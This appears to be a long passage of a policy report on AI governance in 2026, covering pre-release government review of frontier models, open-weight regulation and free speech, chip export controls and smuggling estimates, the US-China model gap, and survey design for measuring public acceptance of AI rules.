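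### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, had already set out a plan for such cooperation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models this request covers. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, and according to Just Security, the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

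Ten days later the government shut down Fable 5. When it lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Critics on the left and right now call the system licensing in practice. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes this case, and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June.

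The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) says it was still secret on October 13, and The Information reported in November that the government was refusing to release information about it. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS).

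There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since a company could train a model to do well on questions it had seen. But that doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal. While those rules are secret, companies in the system can at least judge how the government treats them, but smaller developers, users and allies have no information to go on. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. This is hypothetical, but if the rules were secret, outsiders couldn't check whether it had happened.

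Early review could still be worth a short delay. The best argument for it is that defenders need a stronger model before attackers get it. The blogger thezvi points out in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that if both get it on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish repairing their software.

How much a head start is worth depends on how fast people repair things. Suppose a new model reveals a large number of flaws, and each day software makers fix 3% of those that remain. After 30 days they will have fixed

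1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 60%

But if they fix only 1% a day, the figure is 26%, and most of the flaws will remain when attackers get the model.

The executive order gives defenders less of a head start than it may appear to. The 30-day review takes place before trusted partners get the model, so a water company or a bank cannot use that time to repair anything unless the government shares what it finds. The order does set up a clearinghouse for this. Otherwise, the head start is the later period when only the partners have access. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the review might even use up time that the partners needed.

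Review also works only if both sides agree on what counts as a serious problem. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total testing its safeguards with Anthropic. The US government was nonetheless alarmed three days after the release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs and how easy it is to find. By the company's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on at least the first measure. If the government and Anthropic had agreed on such a scale in May, they might have avoided the dispute in June.

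The executive order could be a useful start for those who want compulsory review. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a mandatory system would need a government test that can detect when a model has become dangerous. The voluntary version has a gap because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, a major developer can decline to take part.

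### Are model weights speech?

A law that required a licence to publish model weights would face another objection in the United States, where the First Amendment protects free speech. This continues the dispute over Bernstein's encryption program, but programmers could read his source code and learn from it, while nobody reads the hundreds of billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. For that reason, one essay in Lawfare argues that there is no general right to publish weights. Another Lawfare essay argues that such rules call for strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling need and restrict no more than necessary. Supporters of this view can point out that a language model is trained on an enormous body of speech and that people use it to produce more speech.

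The law on regulating open-weight models is still unsettled. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but still recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

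This seems wise, because such protections would make a licence more acceptable even if the courts never required them. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that film censors had to decide quickly, and that a censor who wanted to ban a film had to prove the case in court. An office that licensed weights could follow the same rules. It would have to act before publication, but it could still meet a firm deadline. Lutnick's letter set no deadline for the government.

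The argument over weights does not directly apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic never published its weights. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion Legaltech instead compared the model and its answers to books and films, which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. That exemption is in a different law from the one Lutnick used, so the comparison may not have helped the company much.

### Companies that hold back their own models

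Developers were limiting access to their own models long before the government took an interest. Three cases show how the practice has changed:

| Model | Who decided | How long | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | OpenAI | February to November 2019 | The public had smaller versions |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | From April 2026; the public got Fable 5 in June | Partners in Project Glasswing |
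| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | From June 26 to about July 8, 2026 | A small group whose names the government knew |

GPT-2 was an early language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news and spam, so it published three smaller versions over several months before the full one. In August 2019, while the largest version was still private, two computer-science graduates used about $50,000 worth of computing power to build a copy, which they published. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Misuse didn't become a visible problem even after the copy appeared, so it is more likely that GPT-2 was never very dangerous than that the delay gave people time to prepare.

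Anthropic had better evidence of danger when it limited Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit security flaws well enough to alarm Washington and Silicon Valley, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model.

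A company needs no special legal authority to limit who may use its model, because it owns the model and can mostly choose its customers. But in the example drawn from Abiri's argument, the researcher it turns away can still ask who gave it the right to decide whose computers become safer first. The known Glasswing partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon is also an Anthropic investor and the source of the report that led to the shutdown. A small software firm without access might well suspect that the partners were chosen for their money or connections. Publishing the selection criteria and reserving places for the volunteers who maintain widely used free software would help reduce that suspicion.

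Froman thinks it was settled in June that the government, not companies, will determine whether a model is too dangerous. This could give the decision a better claim to legitimacy, because voters can remove a government. But in the case of GPT-5.6, the public did not know the government's criteria or its reasons. Sam Altman called the limited initial release "bad news" and promised a general release as fast as possible. His compliance with the government's request is weak evidence that he thought it justified.

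The best available evidence that holding a model back has helped defenders comes from Project Glasswing. According to Cody, it had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the June shutdown. How many people this protected depends on how many of the flaws software makers repaired before attackers could find them, and how many the software makers would have found anyway with older models. The second number could be large, since weaker models matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report. But Anthropic described those flaws as relatively simple, so older models may do much worse on harder ones.

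The length of the delay is also uncertain. About two months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, but Fable 5 had safeguards that kept most of its hacking ability from the public, so attackers may still have lacked an equivalent tool after June. But they already had some capability, because GPT-5.5 could occasionally complete the British test attack. Anthropic and its partners could settle part of the question by publishing when they found and fixed each serious flaw, and whether an older model could also find it.

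## Export controls on AI chips

The Commerce Department could cut foreigners off from Fable 5 overnight because Anthropic ran the model on its own servers. It can't cut off access to models that Chinese companies build themselves, so since 2022 it has tried to limit the chips those companies can get to build them. This works slowly at best, because a company can keep using its existing chips for years.

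### How the controls work

Anyone who wants to export a restricted chip must apply for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. Two entries on the bureau's control list, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, cover most advanced AI hardware. Speed is the main thing that puts a chip on the list. Since October 2023 the usual measure has been

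total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

and the main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion and scores about 2,400.

The bureau also claims authority over many chips made abroad if the factory used American software or equipment, as nearly every advanced factory does. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC therefore needs a US licence to make advanced chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Huawei got around this requirement through a shell company, which illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC until 2024, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025).

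Separate controls cover the machines that make chips. The most important use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs over $100 million. In 2018, the US government began pressing the Netherlands to block their export to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019.

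*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the chip rules depend on somebody being able to check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, notice when chips pass through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computing power. The controls provide no means of doing any of this, which leaves a large practical gap.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
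| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking tools going to China |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds, which catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the old ones |
| December 2024 | Limits on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| May 2025 | The bureau announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
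| July 2025 | The US allows H20 sales again, and China then restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will allow sales of the H200, nearly seven times as fast as the H20 by the formula above |
| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access and for chips going to five more countries |

### Three aims

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) describes the controls as meant to hold back both the military and the commercial systems of potential adversaries. The November 2026 rule is narrower. Its text concerns the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The controls on EUV machines aim to keep China from making advanced chips itself.

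A policy can serve one of these aims and harm another. Selling Chinese companies an older Nvidia chip gives them more computing power to train models, but it could also take customers from Huawei, which would slow China's chip industry. The think tank IFP rejects this argument for selling chips. It says that Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity rather than customers, and that Beijing can create demand for Huawei's chips by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure.

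There is very little public evidence on whether the controls achieve their military aim. Estimates of China's total computing power don't show how much the armed forces have. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can still give enough chips to a few high-priority projects, although it has too few for everyone. A military project would presumably be one of the priorities, so a national shortage might hardly affect it.

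### Chips made in China

The evidence of success is strongest for chipmaking. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are also much slower, Epoch AI converts both figures to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of operations. Huawei would make 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei would produce just under 4% as much computing power. Even with Huawei at the top of Epoch AI's margin of error and Nvidia at the bottom, the figure is only 6%.

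Other estimates are similar or lower. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) estimated 4% for 2026, deliberately assuming very high production, and expected 2% for 2027. IFP puts Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of American output, according to figures Feith cites for the Hudson Institute.

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production mainly from its memory supply. Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, and China still makes little of it. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory. About 510,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that was stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only the Chinese supply, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

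AI Frontiers argues that without the controls, SMIC would have bought many EUV machines, attracted heavy state investment and probably become second only to TSMC. No one can check this, but it is based on a real sale that the Dutch government blocked. The usual objection is that controls weaken over time because they drive Chinese firms to design American technology out of their products. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) who make this point. The objection may prove right in the 2030s, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

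US government estimates of Chinese AI chip production may be unreliable. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000, many of them with parts from TSMC.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Using customs records and production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. In an earlier estimate based on sales, Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had fallen over time.

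American companies would probably own more chips than Chinese companies even without controls, because they invest far more in AI. But Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, as Epoch AI notes, so cutting off its best chips must have hurt Chinese companies considerably. How much it hurt them depends on how many chips they got anyway.

### Smuggled chips

Recent estimates of smuggling build on one from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10% of the model-training capacity China acquired that year, but the range is 1% to 40%.

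CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, so CNAS assumed there were between 38 and 150, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Intermediate values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips give a total of 120,000. The range is so wide because multiplying the two low values gives about 8,000 chips, while multiplying the two high values gives 1.8 million.

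In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* added a second method, which starts from the other end of the smuggling route. It lists chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that total.

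The correction for undetected smuggling is the weakest part. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but it also considers rates from 10% to 80%, and moving from one of these to the other changes the answer eightfold. Epoch AI combined the two methods and compared the result with the CNAS figures and with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk:

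| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. The top of its range is more than half.

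Newer evidence suggests the low end is unlikely. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. In December 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is enough power for roughly 1.1 million H100s, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts with its supporting equipment. The figure may include chips that arrived in 2026, so it doesn't contradict Epoch AI's median.

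### Rented chips

Smuggling is evasion, but renting chips abroad was mostly legal until November 2026, which made it substitution, possibly on a larger scale than smuggling. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025, of which about 9 million are available to rent. The 9 million is the size of the rental market, not the amount Chinese companies used. If they rented a little over 7% of it, they got as much computing power from renting as Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

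ComplexDiscovery reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Thailand is one of the five countries the November rule added.

SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the new rule has delayed or cancelled. That is good evidence that sellers are taking the rule seriously, but it is too early to say whether Chinese developers have less computing power as a result. Sellers have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and use foreign data centres to run finished models. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that enforcing the controls requires something like a "know your customer" scheme, in which cloud companies must find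 out who is renting from them.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of ability, shows that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The Commerce Department's testers at CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a shorter lag, citing the software organisation Mozilla, and EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports an even shorter one.

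| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best models, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models and the best American ones | 4 months |
| EconoTimes | Kimi K3.1 Pro and one proprietary American model | 93 days |

The 93-day lag, like the 90-day estimate in the debate over the NSA's pause, is at the low end. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with one American model in that time but still trails the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on another index. The lag also varies by skill. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was well below the newest leading models at hacking, the ability that worried Washington most in June.

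Differences in test scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best models from the two countries only 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global (2026). When both models answer nearly every question correctly, a few percentage points can represent many months of work. Outsiders also mostly compare released models, so their estimates leave out any stronger ones that American companies are holding back.

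### Would the lag be different without controls?

The lag alone doesn't show that the controls work, since Chinese models might have trailed by seven months anyway. Serious people disagree about whether the controls widened the lead, had no effect, or narrowed it by spurring Chinese engineers on. Suppose officials wanted a 12-month lead. If the lead without controls would have been four months, the controls get an effectiveness score of (7 − 4) / (12 − 4), or about 0.38. They score 0 if it would have been seven months, and −0.25 if it would have been eight.

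Those who think the controls widen the gap can cite Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang had a reason to complain about the controls, but he was also better placed than most to know what was holding DeepSeek back.

A simple calculation shows how a shortage of chips could turn into a delay. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed to match a given model to a third each year, and that a Chinese company has half as much as its American rival but is equally skilled. It can match the rival's model once the requirement has halved, which takes

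ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years

or between seven and eight months. With a quarter as much computing power, it would need about 15 months. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country with a tenth of the world's computing power need not be many years behind. The delay grows slowly as the shortage gets worse, and it depends on what the best-equipped company has rather than on the national total.

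According to AI Frontiers, the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models by mid-2025. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) supports part of this view. It examines how much computing power researchers needed to develop the techniques behind today's best models, and how many they could still have discovered if that power had been capped. Most of the techniques required so little that hardware controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods, but companies still need chips to use those methods.

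DeepSeek's success is better evidence that the first export threshold was too loose than that engineers can do without good chips. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, which complied with the 2022 rules. Its V3 and R1 models, which impressed many people in early 2025, are still the usual example for the most pessimistic view of the controls, that scarcity made Chinese engineers better. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Brookings Institution article for the claim that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress.

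tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China could do alone from what it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If distillation keeps Chinese companies close behind, their lag partly reflects how quickly they can copy American models. Tighter chip controls might then do little to change that lag, and a pause by American companies would slow Chinese companies too.

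The controls have probably lengthened the lag somewhat, though nobody knows by how much. Chinese companies go to great lengths to smuggle the chips, so it would be surprising if the chips made no difference. The effect may also grow. RAND estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's, so the disadvantage gets more expensive as clusters get larger. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the lag could reach nine months.

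The controls may limit the number of people who can use Chinese models more than the quality of the best ones. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, though this may be partly because they charge less. But AI Frontiers mentions reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were unused, often because state-owned firms managed their data centres badly. If those reports are right, a shortage of chips explains only part of the problem.

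### When anyone can download the model

A company without enough chips to train a good model can download an open-weight model that somebody else trained. It still needs chips to run or adapt it, but far fewer. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so the company gives up a few months of progress and saves most of the cost of training.

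The AI Diffusion Rule would not have closed this route. It required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm King & Spalding explains, but it exempted weights that anyone can download. Officials could have done little else about models already online. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only "at the right chokepoints".

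Governments still have several ways to restrict AI. They can act before publication, while the weights are still on one company's servers. They can require companies to watch for customers who are distilling a hosted model. They can also restrict chips, because serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips. But none of these measures would do much about a small group that wants one copy of a dangerous model. Such a group needs few chips and could rent them without attracting attention.

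American rules also work poorly against Chinese developers. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and the US government cannot force the company to withdraw them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". More than 230 technology companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, warned against broad restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would lead universities and start-ups around the world to build on Chinese models instead.

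### Who has to accept the controls

The general public hardly notices chip controls, so the groups that can make them fail are chip companies, allied governments and countries that get less access to chips than others.

Nvidia seems to have complied grudgingly rather than defied the controls, designing a slower chip to meet the thresholds each time they changed. The April 2025 licence requirement threatened to cut a single quarter's sales by $8 billion, so the company had a financial reason to oppose it, whether or not it also objected on principle. A CSIS study of thirty firms found that the controls had not harmed innovation, which suggests that the industry has coped with them so far. The employees accused of diverting Supermicro's servers presumably wanted money, and their case doesn't show that the industry considers the rules wrongful.

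Allied cooperation matters most for controls on chipmaking tools. Dutch consent was enough to keep EUV machines out of China because one Dutch company makes them all. Japan, the other foreign country that makes advanced tools, adopted controls similar to the American ones soon after October 2022. Both countries acted under US pressure, so they may not have cooperated out of conviction. But their cooperation has lasted for years, and without it China could have bought abroad much of what American firms could not sell it.

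Countries with less access have the strongest grounds for complaint. The Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers. Countries in the middle tier could earn better treatment, but not the treatment the closest allies got. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* compares them to a traveller who can upgrade to business class but not to first. The November 2026 rule singles out five countries, and the Commerce Department issued it as an "interim final" rule, without inviting comments beforehand. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that countries may build their own alternatives if they come to see American policy as protectionist or unpredictable.

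Countries subject to the controls have had few alternative suppliers so far. AI Frontiers found only one announced deal to install Huawei's AI chips abroad, which was for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted it. A country with no other supplier will put up with rules it resents, so its compliance now is weak evidence of what it would do if Huawei had chips to spare. The missing Malaysian export records might reflect quiet resentment, but they could also be missing because smugglers lied to customs.

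Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so buyers there can shop for them fairly openly. US enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on catching sellers before the chips arrive.

### Why the government changed its mind

The reversals since 2025 mostly had causes other than a belief that the controls were wrongful.

According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule before its main obligations took effect, so poor results cannot explain the decision. Lobbying and the change of president would probably have been enough to end the rule, even without the allies' protests.

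The reversal on the H20 looks like bargaining. Lutnick linked it to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for it. By then, smugglers were also evading export controls. The Financial Times found that they moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, but the most sought-after was the B200, which the US had never allowed Nvidia to sell there. The smuggling was a reason to enforce the older rules better, but it was little evidence of whether the H20 control was working. China restricted H20 imports soon afterwards, which shows that lifting a control doesn't guarantee sales.

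Officials did argue that the H200 controls were not working. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, they worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor and making the controls less effective. CFR's own figures suggested the opposite, and Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 agrees with them. Money also played a part, since Preface's *Executive Briefing* lists a condition that the sellers share 25% of the revenue. If worry about Huawei decided the matter, the government relaxed a control because of an effectiveness failure that probably hadn't happened.

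The government tightened the controls in November 2026 because of a real weakness, but officials and lawmakers had known about it for a long time. The politics had changed. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days earlier in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, and the Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), called the "long-awaited" rule a sign of the scandal's influence on policy. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) notes that the rule also came just before President Trump's talks with Xi Jinping, so Trump could offer to relax it in exchange for something else. If he does, the rule may end before anyone can tell whether it has reduced Chinese companies' computing power.

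## How to monitor public acceptance

In September and early October 2026, at least five pollsters published surveys of what Americans think about AI. Most people want more caution, but hardly any of the questions were about a rule that already applied to the people answering, so the results are little help in predicting whether people will tolerate one.

### What people say about rules in general

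Surveys that ask about one goal at a time tend to make every goal look popular. To avoid this, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had people choose between proposals. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries nine pairs each of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could tell how much each one affected people's choices.

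People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. This somewhat understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, and those choices couldn't show which aim people preferred. In the other 57%, the gap must have been about 21 points (0.12 / 0.57), so people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time and the innovation proposal about 40%.

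The pattern varied by country:

| Country | Safety over innovation? | Governments or firms? | National or international? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Strong preference | Governments | International |
| Germany | Strong preference | Governments | International |
| United States | Strong preference | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Weaker preference | Firms, slightly | International |
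| South Africa | Weaker preference | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest preference | No clear preference | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |

The Chinese result also leaned towards safety, but not by enough to rule out chance. People in China agreed more strongly than people in any of the other six countries that AI requires regulation, so this result does not mean that they oppose it.

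Lundgren and Tallberg argue that rules are more likely to be followed if they match what citizens want. That is plausible, but they did not measure compliance, and none of their proposals took anything away from the people choosing between them.

In *Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification*, Kieslich and Lünich (2024) asked 983 German citizens about more specific rules for police systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. Respondents to the survey, conducted in the summer of 2023, rated three measures: a ban, compulsory independent testing, and registration in a public database. The sample came from a volunteer panel and does not represent Germany, so it is a poor guide to how popular each measure is, but it is more useful for studying how attitudes are related. People who trusted the police were less likely to want a ban, but trust made no clear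 difference to support for testing or registration. Support for a ban may therefore partly reflect what people think of the police, and could change after a police scandal even if the technology stayed the same.

In the newest American polls, between about half and two-thirds of respondents say AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the figure at 64% of adults in September 2026, almost the same as the 63% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), from February. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a lower figure, about half of voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

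Polls on outright bans are harder to reconcile. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

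### Why general support predicts so little

People give up nothing when they tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules. Most Americans told pollsters they favoured the 55 mph speed limit, and many of them broke it. The people with the most to lose from AI rules may support them slightly less. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in June and July 2026, 63% of heavy AI users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who did not use it. The gap is small, but the question did not mention any rule that would burden heavy users.

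Many people also know little about what they are judging. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people. The EU's AI Act bans police from identifying people in real time, with some exceptions, but allows them to search recorded video under certain conditions. Kieslich and Lünich described one of these uses to some respondents and the other to the rest, and found no difference in how much regulation the two groups wanted. The respondents may have considered both uses equally dangerous, or they may not have noticed the distinction that lawmakers had argued over.

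Voters asked about the Sanders and Casar bill faced a similar difficulty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A voter who imagines a machine taking over the world may not realise that the definition could cover an assistant she uses at work. The proposal also combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so someone who liked only one had to accept or reject both.

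Wording can change the result even more than knowledge does. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies:

| Restriction | Alternative | Chose the restriction | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | Compulsory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
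| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

So a campaigner could truthfully report that Americans favour a ban on more powerful AI by more than three to one, or that they reject it by about the same margin. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found a similar effect in December 2025. Voters heard an argument for building more data centres, followed by a reply. A reply calling for consumer protection won by 44 points, but one calling for slowing or stopping construction won by only 4.

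Neither figure in such a pair is the true level of support. A poll about a rule already in force should offer the options lawmakers are considering, usually to keep, amend or repeal it.

### Four questions to keep apart

Someone can share a rule's aim while denying that the government had any right to impose it. A survey that only asks whether people support the rule will miss this, so it needs separate questions about the aim, the process, the right to decide and compliance. Here is some sample wording for New York's chatbot law, with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

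| What it measures | Statement |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the aim | "It is important to reduce the harm that companion chatbots do to children." |
| Fairness of the process | "People like me had a fair chance to be heard before this law passed." |
| Right to decide | "Whether or not this law is a good idea, the state legislature had the right to pass it." |
| Willingness to comply | "If I thought one of this law's requirements was pointless, and nobody would check, I would still follow it." |

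The last statement is for developers, because the law binds them. Adult users could respond to this one instead: "If a chatbot asked me to prove my age and I knew an easy way around the check, I would use it." Agreement with this statement is a bad sign, unlike agreement with the others, so including it helps to catch people who agree with everything.

The question about the right to decide comes closest to measuring legitimacy, but it is easy to confuse with a question about who people would prefer to regulate AI. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked who should take the lead on regulating AI, 52% of Americans said the federal government and 15% said the states. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, however, only 16% of voters would stop states from regulating AI. Many people evidently prefer federal rules but still think states have a right to make their own, so the Annenberg result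 doesn't show that they would consider a state law like New York's illegitimate. Preferences also differ by sex and age. According to Fox News, men and voters aged 65 and over preferred Congress to take control of AI development, while women and younger voters thought the industry should monitor itself.

Surveys should also ask about trust in politicians separately. Labow reports that 39% of Americans trust neither party to do a good job on AI, but they might still accept a law that Congress passed in the normal way.

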